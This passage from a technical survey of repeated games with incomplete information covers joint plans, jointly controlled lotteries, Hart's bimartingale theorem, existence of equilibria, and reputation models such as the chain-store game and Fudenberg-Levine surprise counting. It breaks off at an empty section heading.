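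The three-column game from earlier sections shows the difficulty. There, u has peaks of 1 at beliefs of 1/4 and 3/4 and is 0 at 1/2. Suppose player 2's prior for state a is equally likely to be 1/2 or 1/4. If player 1 knew which, player 1 could get a payoff of 1 in either case, by splitting a prior of 1/2 into posteriors of 1/4 and 3/4 and by disclosing nothing when the prior is 1/4.

But any message multiplies the odds of a against b by the same factor, whichever prior player 2 holds. A message that raises 1/2 to 3/4 multiplies the odds by 3, and so raises 1/4 to 1/2, where player 1 earns nothing. The opposite message lowers 1/2 to 1/4, as intended, but also lowers 1/4 to 1/10, where u is 0.4. Disclosing as if the prior were 1/2 gives player 1 an average of 0.625, compared with 0.5 for disclosing nothing. No plan can guarantee more than about 0.65, since player 2 can wait for player 1 to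 finish disclosing and then reveal which prior applies.

The minmax, however, is 1. Sorin and Zamir proved that it equals the value of the game in which player 1 also learns player 2's prior, which here is the average of cav u over the two priors. So the game has no uniform value, even though player 1 knows every payoff.

In Sorin and Zamir's example, player 2 has one of two possible priors, and one of these puts probability 1 on a single table. To earn anything, player 1 has to make the other table look more likely. For some priors, this shifts the beliefs of the uncertain version of player 2 so far that player 2 can hold player 1 to 0 in either case, whereas the minmax is positive. The maxmin and the minmax differ at every prior that gives all the possible combinations positive probability, and in some cases the limit of the values of the finitely repeated games lies strictly between them.

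Sorin and Zamir distinguish the *state of nature*, which here is the payoff table, from the *state of the world*, which also includes each player's beliefs about the table and about the other's beliefs. The cav u theorem requires player 1 to know the state of the world. In a negotiation or a market, an informed party often knows the facts but not how much the other side has guessed. Such a game is formally one with private information on both sides, and the two players' information is correlated because what player 1 knows about the table is evidence about player 2's prior. Sorin and Zamir therefore consider correlation typical whenever a player's private information includes beliefs.

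### Private knowledge of the game's length

Players sometimes do not know how many rounds they will play. In *Repeated games with public uncertain duration process*, Neyman and Sorin consider players who are equally uncertain about this, and divide the expected total payoff by the expected number of rounds. As the expected number of rounds grows, the resulting value converges to the same limit v as in games of known length.

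The outcome changes greatly, however, if one player knows more about the length than the other. In *The value of two-person zero-sum repeated games with incomplete information* (2012), Neyman proved that any number between the maxmin and the minmax is then the value of some long finite game. In Mertens and Zamir's example, suitable private knowledge of the length can produce any value from −1/4 to 0, with the tables and the priors unchanged. The player who knows more about when the game will end has an advantage in the contest to disclose last. This advantage disappears in a game with a uniform value, because each player has one strategy that works in every sufficiently long game, whatever the other knows about the end date.

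## Agreements when interests are not opposed

In a zero-sum game, player 1 discloses information only to earn more at player 2's expense. In most real conflicts, the players' interests are not completely opposed. Both sides in arms talks, for example, may gain from a treaty, provided the better-informed side can tell the truth and be believed. Hart (1982), in *Non-Zero-Sum Two-Person Repeated Games with Incomplete Information*, illustrates the difficulty with a stock market example. Someone who knows that a small company has developed a valuable product cannot buy many of its shares without revealing the news, and other investors must consider whether the purchase is a bluff meant to drive up the price.

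Each state now has two payoff tables, one for each player. The rest of the model is unchanged, and payoffs are long-run averages.

### Joint plans

In reports from the 1960s, Aumann, Maschler and Stearns described the simplest kind of agreement for these games, the *joint plan*.

1. Player 1 picks a message at random, with odds that depend on the state, and sends it by playing an agreed sequence of rows in the first few rounds.
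2. Each message has its own agreed sequence of row-and-column pairs, which the players follow for the rest of the game. Only the long-run frequency of each pair affects their payoffs.
3. If either player departs from the sequence, the other sees it at once and switches to a punishment strategy for good.

Sending the message takes only a few rounds, so it does not affect the players' long-run average payoffs. The plan must be an equilibrium because no court enforces it. Renault gives three conditions that guarantee it is one.

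1. *Player 2 gets enough after each message.* Let v(p) be the most that player 2 can secure in the average of player 2's own tables at belief p. A player 1 who wants to hurt player 2 may do better by first disclosing part of the state, and can hold player 2 down to the convexification of v. The agreed sequence must give player 2 at least this much at the belief that the message produces.
2. *Each type is content with its own message.* In every state, all the messages that player 1 might send must lead to the same payoff for player 1, and no other message may lead to a higher one.
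3. *Player 2 can punish player 1 in every state at once.* Let φ(k) be player 1's payoff from the plan in state k. Player 2 needs a single strategy that keeps player 1's average at or below φ(k) in every state k. By Blackwell's approachability theorem, such a strategy exists exactly when the average of the φ(k) under every belief q is at least u(q).

The third condition applies even after a message that seems to reveal the state, since player 1 may have sent it falsely. Suppose player 1's payoffs are those of the corner game. If player 2 knew the state, they could hold player 1 to 0. Otherwise, player 2 can hold player 1 to x in state a and y in state b only if √x + √y is at least 1. Kohlberg's ceilings of 1/4 and 1/4 just meet this test, but 0.1 and 0.1 do not. Any joint plan must therefore give player 1 at least 1/4 in at least one state.

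The punishment of player 2 is weaker. *Games of Incomplete Information and Myopic Equilibria* (Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk, 2019) points out that it only has to work on average over the states, at player 2's current belief. This is enough because player 2 does not know the state and can only compare expected payoffs.

### When player 2 can believe the message

Suppose player 1 is an adviser who knows which of two pension funds is better. Player 2 is a saver who pays into one of them every month and learns the results only at retirement. Fund A is better in state a and Fund B in state b, and the two states are equally likely. The adviser's choice of row does not affect payoffs, so it serves only as a message. Each cell gives the adviser's payoff and then the saver's.

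| | State a, Fund A | State a, Fund B | State b, Fund A | State b, Fund B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small commission on Fund A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Large commission on Fund A | 3, 2 | 0, 0 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

With the small commission, an honest recommendation is credible. In state a the adviser earns 3 by telling the truth and 0 by lying, and in state b the adviser earns 2 by telling the truth and 1 by lying. An honest recommendation gives the saver 2 in either state, which is the saver's highest payoff in the table. The third condition also holds, because a saver who always chose Fund B would limit the adviser to 0 in state a and 2 in state b.

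With the large commission, the adviser in state b earns 3 by recommending Fund A and only 2 by telling the truth. Vaguer messages don't help. The saver can always secure the better expected payoff at the current belief, and so pays only into Fund A when state a is more likely and only into Fund B when state b is more likely. If one message raised the saver's belief in state a above 1/2, another would have to lower it below 1/2, and the adviser would never send that second message because Fund A pays the adviser more in both states. The belief therefore stays at 1/2, and the saver earns an average of 1 instead of 2.

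The adviser can regain credibility by offering the saver a rebate. Suppose one of the adviser's rows now transfers 1 to the saver in the round it is played. The players agree that the adviser will pay this rebate in every round after recommending Fund A, and never after recommending Fund B. In state a, the adviser earns 3 − 1 = 2 by telling the truth and 0 by lying. In state b, the adviser earns 2 by telling the truth and 3 − 1 = 2 by lying, so lying gains nothing. The saver averages 2.5. The message itself still has no direct effect on payoffs. Repetition enforces the rebate because, if the adviser stops paying, the saver switches permanently to Fund B, which gives the adviser 0 in state a and 2 in state b.

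Hart shows that a joint plan can need K + 1 messages when there are K states, even though player 1 knows nothing except which state is true. In Hart's two-state example, the players can agree on a plan that gives player 1 a payoff of 0 only at beliefs of 1/3, 1/2 and 2/3, where it gives player 2 payoffs of 1, 0 and 1. If the prior is 1/2, a plan that gives player 2 exactly 1/2 has to use all three beliefs, and therefore three messages. However, for every joint plan there is another with at most K messages that gives player 1 the same payoffs and player 2 at least as much.

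### Jointly controlled lotteries

With the large commission, the adviser would prefer to say nothing and have the saver always pay into Fund A without a rebate. The saver can accept this, since both funds look equally good at a belief of 1/2. The adviser then earns 3 in both states and the saver 1. The honest plan with the rebate gives the adviser 2 and the saver 2.5. The players could compromise by tossing a coin to choose between the two plans, but neither has reason to trust a coin the other tosses.

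Aumann, Maschler and Stearns found a way for players to toss a coin together, called a *jointly controlled lottery*. Each player simultaneously picks one of two actions with equal probability, and the combination of their actions determines the result.

| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| Top | Honest plan | Silent plan |
| Bottom | Silent plan | Honest plan |

If either player randomizes evenly, each plan has probability 1/2 whatever the other does, so neither player can change the odds alone. Hart compares this with the children's game in which two players each show one or two fingers, and notes that it is safer than tossing a coin, which one of them might know to be counterfeit. The players can produce other odds by repeating the lottery. To choose the honest plan with probability 2/3, they draw until their actions first match, and pick the honest plan if this happens on an odd-numbered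 draw. The probability of that is 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/32 + … = 2/3.

A fair lottery gives the adviser 2.5 in each state and the saver 1.75. No joint plan without a lottery can match this. In state b the two payoffs add up to at most 4, so a message that proved state b could not give the adviser 2.5 and the saver the 2 that a saver who is certain of the state can secure. Every message the adviser sends in state b must therefore leave state a possible. After such a message, the adviser earns 2.5 in both states only if the saver always pays into Fund A and gets the rebate half the time. The second condition then requires the same terms after every other message, so the saver averages 1.5.

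If neither agreement involved further messages, a lottery between the two would add nothing, because the players could get the same average payoffs by dividing the rounds between the agreements. The lottery helps here because a message follows one of its outcomes.

### Hart's theorem

The players can follow a lottery with a message, the message with another lottery, and so on. In a report whose final version appeared in 1985, Hart proved that every equilibrium payoff can be obtained through such a sequence.

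The proof tracks player 2's belief and player 1's expected payoff in each state as the game proceeds.

- A message moves the belief but leaves player 1's payoffs unchanged, since otherwise player 1 would send only the message that pays more.
- A lottery moves player 1's payoffs but leaves the belief unchanged, since it does not depend on the state.

Both quantities are martingales and only one moves at a time, so the pair is called a *bimartingale*. Hart proved that a pair of payoffs, one for each player, is possible in equilibrium exactly when a bimartingale leads from those payoffs and the prior to agreements that involve no further messages and satisfy the conditions on punishment. Player 2's expected payoff is also a martingale, and it may move at every step.

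To see why every equilibrium has this form, split each round in two and imagine that player 1 moves first, unseen by player 2.

1. In a given state, every row that player 1 might play must lead to the same expected payoff. If one row led to more, player 1 would always play it, and player 2 could not detect the change. So player 1's move can shift the belief but not player 1's payoffs.
2. Player 2 then picks a column without knowing the state. This can shift player 1's expected payoffs but not the belief.

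Bounded martingales converge, so in the long run the players have almost nothing left to reveal or decide and are close to an agreement that involves no messages.

Conversely, Hart turns any such process into an equilibrium. The players send messages and hold lotteries only in rounds 1, 2, 6, 24, 120 and so on, using round n! for the nth step of the process. In all other rounds they play the sequence that fits the current point of the process. The gaps grow so quickly that the latest one makes up almost all of the rounds so far, so the average payoff follows the process to its limit. Neither player gains by deviating, because player 1 is indifferent between messages, neither player can bias a lottery, and the opponent sees and punishes any other deviation. These strategies form a uniform equilibrium, and Hart shows that a weaker definition, which lets the necessary length of the game depend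 on the deviation, would add no payoffs.

The rule that only one quantity moves at a time limits where the process can end. Suppose it must end at one of the points (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), where the first coordinate is the belief and the second is player 1's payoff. A single three-way draw could reach these points from (1/3, 1/3), but no bimartingale can, because the expected product of the coordinates stays constant when only one moves at a time. That product is 1/9 at the start and 0 at all three end points.

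### Four frogs

Aumann and Hart showed in 1986, with a geometric example called the "four frogs", that an equilibrium may need an unlimited number of steps. The process must end at one of four points, the frogs: (1/3, 0), (0, 2/3), (2/3, 1) and (1, 1/3). From each of four inner points, it jumps to a frog or to the next inner point, with probability 1/2 each.

| Current point | Frog | Next inner point | Coordinate that stays fixed |
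|---|---|---|---|
| (1/3, 1/3) | (1/3, 0) | (1/3, 2/3) | First |
| (1/3, 2/3) | (0, 2/3) | (2/3, 2/3) | Second |
| (2/3, 2/3) | (2/3, 1) | (2/3, 1/3) | First |
| (2/3, 1/3) | (1, 1/3) | (1/3, 1/3) | Second |

In every row, the current point is halfway between the two possible next points, so the process is a bimartingale. It ends after two steps on average, but the number of steps has no upper bound.

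No process with a fixed maximum number of steps can do the same. Its last step would have to be a choice between frogs that share a coordinate, and no two of them do, so that step would involve no choice and could be left out. The same is then true of each earlier step in turn, so the process would have to begin at a frog.

The frogs example uses points in a square rather than a game, and in 1982 Hart left open whether an actual game could need an unlimited number of steps. Pęski (2008), in *Repeated games with incomplete information on one side*, reports that games without discounting can have equilibrium payoffs that a limited number of revelations cannot even approximate. Rosenberg, Solan and Vieille (2018), in *Strategic Information Exchange*, credit Françoise Forges with a 1990 example in which players talk before playing a game once, and unlimited conversation leads to payoffs that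 no conversation of limited length can reach.

### Whether an equilibrium exists

Hart's theorem describes the equilibrium payoffs but doesn't show that any exist. Sylvain Sorin proved in 1983 that an equilibrium joint plan always exists when there are two states, and Simon, Spież and Toruńczyk extended this to any finite number of states in 1995. So there is always an equilibrium that needs only one round of messages, though others may need many.

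The hard part of the proof is to find beliefs on different sides of the prior at which the same payoffs for player 1 are possible, so that player 1 is indifferent between the messages that lead to them. The general proof uses a new theorem related to the Borsuk–Ulam theorem in topology. Renault explains that the new theorem is easy to prove with two states. Beliefs then lie on a line, and the relevant quantity can take only finitely many values and cannot jump. It must therefore be constant along a stretch around the prior, and the two ends of that stretch can serve as the beliefs.

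In 2016 Abraham Neyman asked whether an equilibrium still exists if a few early rounds also count, for instance if the first round makes up a third of the total payoff and the long-run average makes up the rest. Player 1 must then balance an immediate gain against the information it reveals. With the payoffs of the zero-sum corner game and even odds, suppose player 1 plays the row that fits the state with probability x in the first round. This earns x/2 in that round and moves player 2's belief to x or 1 − x, at which the rest of the game is worth x(1 − x). The total, x/6 + 2x(1 − x)/3, is largest at x = 5/8. Player 1 then earns about 0.26, slightly more than the 0.25 from hiding the state completely.

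When payoffs are not zero-sum, this kind of maximization is the wrong test. Player 2 still interprets each row using the probabilities that player 1 is supposed to use, so every row player 1 might play must be equally good for player 1 under that fixed interpretation. Simon and colleagues call such a solution a *myopic equilibrium*. Their first answer to Neyman's question was "definitively not!", but they then used this concept to prove that an equilibrium always exists.

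Renault listed two existence questions as open in 2018. One is whether an equilibrium always exists when two players see only signals of each other's actions. An equilibrium does exist if the signals do not depend on the state, and more generally if player 1 can send signals that reveal nothing about the state.

The other question concerns games with more than two players, all but one of whom know the state. For three players and two states, Renault had shown that there is always an equilibrium in which the informed players reveal the state completely, or one in which a single informed player follows a joint plan. The question was still open for larger games. A new difficulty arises with three players. If the two informed players point to different states, the uninformed player knows only that one of them is lying. Simon and colleagues describe a related problem when players see different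 signals. If player 1 learns that either player 2 or player 3 has broken an agreement, each can blame the other. Punishing player 3 may benefit player 2, so player 2 might break the agreement on purpose.

*Information Spillover in Multiple Zero-sum Games* (2021) studies an informed player who faces more than one opponent. It gives a condition under which an equilibrium without signalling exists, even in games where the informed player signals under Aumann and Maschler's optimal strategy. In the three-column game with two equally likely states, for example, the players can agree to play Left and Middle in a quarter of the rounds each and Right in half of them, with Top and Bottom equally often against each column. This pays player 1 an average of 1 in both states, which is the value of the game. The threat of signalling is enough to stop player 2 from gaining by leaving the sequence, because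 player 1 would then switch to the partly revealing strategy and still earn 1. Player 1 cannot gain by leaving it either, because player 2 would then use Kohlberg's strategy and hold player 1 to 1.

An equilibrium may fail to exist if player 2 also has a little private information, as in Sorin and Zamir's games with information on one and a half sides.

### Known own payoffs

In many relationships, each side knows what every outcome is worth to itself. A retailer who orders from a manufacturer every month knows its own profit from each contract, but not the manufacturer's costs. In the model, player 2's payoffs then don't depend on the state. Jonathan Shalev and Gil Koren showed in the 1990s that this makes the theory much simpler, because player 1 can reveal the state at the start without ruling out any equilibrium payoff.

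Pęski explains why anything player 1 gains by withholding the state could also be gained by disclosing it immediately. Suppose player 2 can secure a payoff of m in every round, whatever the state. An equilibrium must then give player 2 at least m in each state, not just on average across states. If player 2 got less than m in state a and more in state b, player 1 would have to act differently in the two states infinitely often. Player 2 would eventually recognize state a and could secure m from then on, which would bring the long-run average to at least m because earlier rounds do not affect it.

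Koren extended the result to games in which both players have private information and know their own payoffs, but a uniform equilibrium may not exist in those games.

### Patient players who still discount

The argument depends on the long-run average, which gives no weight to any finite number of early rounds. With discounting, suppose player 2 can secure 1 per round in both states, which are equally likely, but accepts 0 during an opening phase that makes up a fifth of the discounted total. Player 1 then reveals the state, and player 2 gets 1 per round in state b and 1.5 in state a. Player 2 expects 0.8 × 1.25 = 1 at the outset, so the agreement is acceptable, although player 2 gets only 0.8 in state b. If the players are more patient, a longer opening phase can still make up a fifth of the total.

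As players become more patient, the equilibrium payoffs of the discounted game include all those of the undiscounted game, and usually more. In repeated games without private information, the two sets are the same.

Pęski's main result describes the larger set when there are two states, each player knows their own payoffs and the discount factors are equal. It also requires that an open region of payoffs for the two types of player 1 be achievable whichever type player 2 believes is the true one. Without such a region, the players would have no room to adjust future rewards and punishments. Under these assumptions, the limiting set consists of the payoffs for which, after every possible history, each player expects at least what that player can secure and neither type of player 1 can gain by imitating the other.

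Pęski shows that equilibria in which player 1 reveals information in a bounded number of rounds can approximate any such payoff, so approximation never requires an endless process like the four frogs. The proof supposes that some payoff lies beyond the proposed boundary. Then at least one possible continuation must lie even further beyond it, unless player 1 reveals a substantial amount of information. Player 1 has only a limited amount to reveal, so the distance from the boundary would eventually exceed any possible payoff, a contradiction. It would not be enough to show that beliefs settle down, since they also do so in undiscounted games, where some payoffs need an endless process. Models of reputation, in which player 1 may be committed to one action, also start from player 2's doubts about player 1's type.

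### Trading information

Rosenberg and colleagues study discounted games in which both players hold information and neither can directly affect the other's payoff. In their leading example, two biased coins are each tossed once and land on their more likely side with probability 2/3. In every round, each player guesses how their own coin landed and earns 1 for a correct guess. Neither player sees these payoffs, but each knows how the other's coin landed. They can't talk, so they can pass on information only through their guesses.

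A player who ignores the other earns 2/3 per round. To send a message, a player must sometimes guess the less likely side, which wins with probability 1/3 and so lowers the expected payoff by 1/3 in that round. This loss is the same however much the guess reveals. No player will accept it without expecting something in return, which rules out a simple swap of information in the first round. A player who learned the answer in that round could guess correctly forever, and so would have had no reason to accept the loss. If the last round is known, no player wants to be the last to disclose, so no information is exchanged and 2/3 is the only equilibrium payoff.

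If the game has no fixed end, the players can trade information gradually without ever finishing. Most of the exchange happens early, and small later disclosures make up for the payoff each player has already given up. As the players become more patient, each player's equilibrium payoffs fill the whole range from 2/3 to 1. Without discounting, the problem would disappear because sending a message would not reduce a player's payoff.

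The result requires each player's information to be useful to the other, not just informative. Suppose a player's prior belief is 3/4 that a coin landed heads, and the other player has a clue that is right two times out of three. The clue would move the belief to 6/7 if it points to heads and to 3/5 if it points to tails. Heads is the better guess in both cases, so the clue is of no use to the player.

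## Reputation and learning from repeated play

Private information can concern how a player behaves instead of which payoff table applies. Suppose opponents give a small probability to player 1 being a *commitment type*, a player who takes one particular action in every round, whatever happens. The *ordinary type* of player 1 maximizes its own payoff, but it may profit if opponents mistake it for the commitment type, which they will do only if it acts like one. Player 1's *reputation* is the probability that opponents give to the commitment type. Player 1 did best in the corner game by leaving player 2's belief unchanged, but a player building a reputation wants to raise this probability and may have to accept worse payoffs for a while to do it.

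### The chain-store game

A chain store has branches in many towns. In each town in turn, one local rival decides whether to open a competing shop, having seen what happened in the earlier towns. If the rival enters, the store either accommodates it or fights it with a price war. Kreps and Wilson (1982), in *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, allow a range of payoffs, of which these are one case:

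| | Rival stays out | Rival enters, store accommodates | Rival enters, store fights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store | 2 | 0 | −1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1/2 | −1/2 |

Reinhard Selten showed in the 1970s that threats are useless here if everyone knows these payoffs. In the last town the store has no later rivals to deter, so it accommodates, and the rival enters. In the town before, fighting would lower the store's payoff by 1 and change nothing in the last town, so it accommodates there too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, back to the first. Selten called this a paradox because real firms do seem to fight early rivals to discourage later ones. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, asks what rival 101 should do if the first hundred all entered and the store fought every one of them, contradicting the theory each time.

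Kreps and Wilson's answer is to let the rivals suspect, with a small probability p, that the store enjoys fighting and always does it. In the equilibrium they describe, a rival who faces the store with n towns left (counting this one) enters if p is below (1/2)ⁿ and stays out if p is above it. Take p = 1/10. Since 1/16 is less than 1/10 and 1/8 is more, rivals stay out until three towns remain. From then on the play goes like this:

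1. The rival with three towns left enters. An ordinary store fights with probability 1/3, so the rival expects a fight with probability 0.1 + 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.4 and earns 0.1 on average.
2. If the store accommodates, everyone knows that it is ordinary, and the last two rivals enter safely.
3. If the store fights, its reputation rises to 0.1/0.4 = 1/4. The next rival is then exactly indifferent, and stays out half the time.

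That half chance of earning 2 offsets the 1 the store lost by fighting, so an ordinary store is willing to choose at random in step 1. In terms of the splitting lemma, the store has split the belief of 1/10 into a belief of 0 with probability 0.6 and a belief of 1/4 with probability 0.4.

With many towns left, an ordinary store would certainly fight any rival that entered, because accommodating one would encourage every later rival to enter. The rivals know this and stay out, so the store never has to fight and nobody learns anything about it. A reputation of one in a thousand is enough to keep rivals out until nine towns remain. As the number of towns grows, the store's average payoff per town therefore approaches 2 for any positive p, while for p = 0 it is 0.

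Kreps and Wilson prove that play must follow this course in every equilibrium in which a fight never lowers the store's reputation. Without that condition, there are odd equilibria in which rivals take a fight as a sign of weakness. Kreps and Wilson also credit Paul Milgrom with observing that the reputation effect can arise even when every rival knows that the store is ordinary, as long as they are unsure whether the other rivals know it. Milgrom and Roberts (1982) developed this version in a companion article, and the four economists jointly applied the same idea to the prisoner's dilemma. If each player has a small probability of being committed to copying the opponent's last move, two ordinary players cooperate until near the end of a game of known length.

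These results are limited because they depend on which unusual type the opponents have in mind. In the chain-store game, for example, a small chance that the store always accommodates would change nothing. Wolitzky cites a 1986 theorem by Drew Fudenberg and Eric Maskin showing more generally that, with a suitably chosen commitment type, however improbable, nearly any average payoffs better than those of a stage-game equilibrium can arise. Someone who does not know what the opponents suspect would therefore get no prediction from these results.

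### Counting surprises

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, find a lower bound on player 1's equilibrium payoff without solving for the equilibrium. They ask what payoff player 1 could secure by always playing one well-chosen action. Any equilibrium must give player 1 at least that much, since otherwise player 1 would switch to always playing that action.

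A patient player meets a succession of opponents, who each play one round and see all earlier actions. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2003) uses a small game that can be read as a firm serving customers. The firm chooses its effort while the customer chooses which version to order. Each cell gives the firm's payoff, then the customer's.

| | Deluxe | Plain |
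|---|---|---|
| High effort | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| Low effort | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

In a single round the firm is better off with low effort whatever the customer does, so the customer orders the plain version and both get 1. If the firm could publicly commit to high effort, the customer would order the deluxe version and the firm would get 2. The action player 1 would most like to commit to publicly is the *Stackelberg action*, and 2 is the firm's *Stackelberg payoff*. A customer who expects high effort with probability x gets 3x from the deluxe version and 1 + x from the plain one, so orders the deluxe version whenever x is above 1/2.

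Suppose now that customers believe with probability μ that the firm is a type that always makes a high effort, and that the firm does make a high effort every time, whatever its real type. Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, sets out the argument step by step.

1. Let π₁ be the probability that the first customer gives to high effort, counting all the types of firm that might provide it. The committed firm provides it for certain, so by Bayes' rule the reputation after one high effort is μ/π₁.
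2. The same happens in every round. After t rounds the reputation is μ/(π₁π₂…π_t).
3. A reputation is a probability and cannot exceed 1, so the product π₁π₂…π_t can never fall below μ.
4. Call a round a surprise if the customer gave high effort a probability of 1/2 or less. Each surprise at least halves the product, so after K surprises it is at most (1/2)^K.
5. Hence (1/2)^K is at least μ, which means that K is at most log μ / log(1/2).

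With a prior of 1/100 the limit is 6.6, so there are at most six surprises. Six surprises would raise the reputation to at least 64 per cent, and a seventh would take it past 100 per cent. For a prior μ and a threshold q, the limit is log μ / log q. If customers ordered the deluxe version only when they were 90 per cent sure of high effort, there could be up to 43 surprises.

Aumann and Maschler's cap on total learning holds only on average, but this one holds along every history in which the firm keeps up its effort. It doesn't fix when the surprises come, so they may be scattered over thousands of rounds. It also doesn't matter which other types the customers consider possible, as long as they include the one that always makes a high effort.

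A customer who orders the plain version must have given high effort a probability of 1/2 or less, so this happens at most K times. At worst all K of these rounds come first, when they weigh most, and the firm earns 0 in each. With discount factor δ, the firm is then sure of

(1 − δ^K) × 0 + δ^K × 2 = 2δ^K.

| Prior for the committed firm | Most surprises | Guarantee at δ = 0.9 | at δ = 0.99 | at δ = 0.999 |
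|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 3 | 1.46 | 1.94 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 1.06 | 1.88 | 1.99 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9 | 0.77 | 1.83 | 1.98 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 19 | 0.27 | 1.65 | 1.96 |

A firm that always makes a low effort earns at least 1 per round, so the entries below 1 add no information. For a patient firm, however, even a very small probability μ that it is committed is valuable. The shortfall is roughly proportional to (1 − δ) times the logarithm of 1/μ, so dividing μ by 1,000 adds only about ten surprises.

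Reputation reverses the usual effect of patience. If customers are certain that the firm is ordinary, a patient firm's equilibrium payoff can be anything from 1 to 2, consistent with the folk theorem. If they give the committed type any positive probability, the lower end of that range rises to 2 as δ approaches 1.

In some games a reputation gains player 1 nothing. In the corner game, a known commitment to Top would hurt player 1 badly, since player 2 would always answer with Right. In the firm's game, a reputation for sometimes slacking would be better than one for always making a high effort. A firm known to make a high effort just over half the time still sells the deluxe version and earns almost 2.5. Customers can't check such a mixture from one round to the next, so in their 1992 sequel Fudenberg and Levine prove a bound that holds only with high probability.

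### What the bound leaves out

The bound is derived by counting rounds in which opponents see the long-run player's action, but they may not see it when players move in sequence. Fudenberg and Levine note that their result then needs modifying, because two different strategies can produce the same observed play. This is harmless in the chain-store game, since a rival who stays out gives the store what it wants. But when a customer stays at home, the firm gains nothing and has no chance to surprise the customer, who learns nothing about how it would have acted.

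Reputation concerns can even make a long-run player worse off. Suppose a car mechanic's customers fear that some mechanics replace every engine, needed or not. Each time an honest mechanic replaces a broken engine, customers become a little more suspicious. After a few such repairs in a row, another might drive all customers away, so the mechanic does a tune-up on a car that needs a new engine. Customers foresee this and stop coming, which leaves the mechanic worse off than if nobody had ever had doubts. Ely, Fudenberg and Levine (2004), in *When is Reputation Bad?*, identify the features of such games. Opponents can decline to take part, and every action that would make them want to take part might look like the work of a bad type. If the Stackelberg type is likely enough, the harm need not occur.

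Patience does not help either if the relationship may end. *Reputation in the Shadow of Exit* (2024) traces Fudenberg and Levine's result to the assumption that the long-lived player expects, with high probability, to play arbitrarily many rounds. The limit of six surprises may still hold, but a doubtful partner who can leave for good may do so after the first. In the table above, a 5 per cent chance per round that the relationship ends for outside reasons has the same effect as extra impatience. It lowers a discount factor of 0.99 to about 0.94, and the guarantee at a prior of 1/100 from 1.88 to 1.38.

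### Why reputations fade

Customers often see only a result that depends partly on luck. In the version of the firm's game that Cripps and colleagues analyse, each round produces a public signal, such as a good or bad review. Suppose high effort earns a good review 80 per cent of the time and low effort 20 per cent of the time. If customers know that the firm is ordinary, even a very patient firm can't average more than 1.67 in any equilibrium, because customers have to react to bad reviews and some of these are just bad luck. If customers think the firm might be a committed type, then under the 1992 theorem a patient firm's average payoff is close to 2.

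Cripps and colleagues proved that this effect is temporary. If the firm is ordinary, customers' belief that it is the committed type goes to zero with probability one in every equilibrium.

Suppose instead that the belief settled at some positive level. This can happen only if reviews no longer help customers tell the two types apart, so customers must expect high effort from the ordinary firm too, and they keep ordering the deluxe version. But then one more bad review hardly changes their belief, and the ordinary firm can earn 3 instead of 2 by slacking. It will therefore slack now and then, which contradicts the customers' expectation.

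Each lapse in effort seems to do little harm. If the firm's reputation is 1/2 and customers expect the ordinary firm to exert high effort 90 per cent of the time, a bad review lowers the reputation to 0.43 and a good one raises it to 0.52. But the ordinary firm gets good reviews 74 per cent of the time and the committed firm 80 per cent, a difference that is clear after a thousand reviews.

The proof assumes that every review is possible after every effort and that the long-run frequency of reviews identifies the effort. It also assumes that the commitment action isn't an equilibrium of the single round, since otherwise the firm would have no reason to stop playing it. If customers see the effort itself, a reputation for always making a high effort can last forever, because a single low effort would reveal that the firm isn't committed to high effort and end the deluxe orders. In *Disappearing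 Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships*, Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) study the same question when customers' beliefs are private, so that the firm doesn't know its own reputation.

This is consistent with Fudenberg and Levine's theorem, which measures the firm's payoff from the first round, where discounting makes the distant future almost irrelevant. At δ = 0.999, all rounds after the ten-thousandth carry less than 0.005 per cent of the weight. But customers who arrive in those rounds bear their losses in full. Cripps and colleagues show that, under a technical condition, some equilibria settle permanently into low effort and plain orders with probability as close to one as desired. A customer would therefore prefer to arrive early. The result also matters to anyone who observes a relationship without knowing how long it has lasted.

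Old firms do have reputations, though, and Wolitzky describes two explanations. One is that the type changes now and then, for instance when a firm gets new owners. Mehmet Ekmekci, Olivier Gossner and Andrea Wilson showed in 2012 that a small constant chance ρ of the type being redrawn each round restores the payoff bound at every point in the game, with ρμ in place of μ. The bound depends on ρμ only through its logarithm, so it weakens very little. With μ = 1/100 and ρ = 1/1,000, the limit on surprises rises from 6 to 16. The other explanation is that customers forget. Qingmin Liu and Andrzej Skrzypacz (2014) study customers who see only the last few rounds. Trust builds gradually while the firm behaves well, the firm exploits it as soon as its visible record is clean, and the cycle begins again.

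### Opponents who are patient too

So far each opponent has cared only about a single round. Suppose player 1 has made a high effort a thousand times. A customer who plays once will conclude that the next effort will be high too, and needs to know nothing else. A patient player 2 who has always ordered the plain version must also consider what will happen after switching to the deluxe one. Player 1 may be following the plan "high effort until the first deluxe order, then punish", and no number of rounds with plain orders can rule this out. Wolitzky explains that the Stackelberg guarantee therefore fails against a patient player 2, even if player 1 is far more patient.

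Several changes restore the reputation result in that case. If the Stackelberg action already holds player 2 to the worst payoff player 1 could inflict, player 2 has nothing to fear from a switch to another action. If noise makes every public outcome possible, player 2 will see how player 1 reacts to many different events and will eventually learn player 1's whole plan. It also helps if player 2 thinks player 1 might be a type who punishes players for not responding to the Stackelberg action.

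The difficulty is greater when the players are equally patient, as Martin Cripps and Jonathan Thomas showed with an example in 1997. Two players each choose between two actions and earn 1 each if both choose the first, and nothing otherwise. Each is committed to the first action with a small probability. If that probability is small enough and both players are patient enough, there is an equilibrium in which both earn almost nothing, even though their interests coincide completely. Persisting with the first action need not secure the good outcome because greater patience increases both the number of rounds player 1 will spend on persuasion and the amount of persuasion player 2 requires before acting on it.

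When two players want conflicting reputations, the typical result is a war of attrition. Kreps and Wilson analyse one in which a single rival can enter repeatedly and may also be a tough type. At each stage, each side is likely to keep fighting but has a small chance of giving in, and the first to give in reveals that it is ordinary. Both typically lose money in the meantime. Wolitzky describes games with two long-lived reputation builders as subtle and not well understood.

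### Learning to predict

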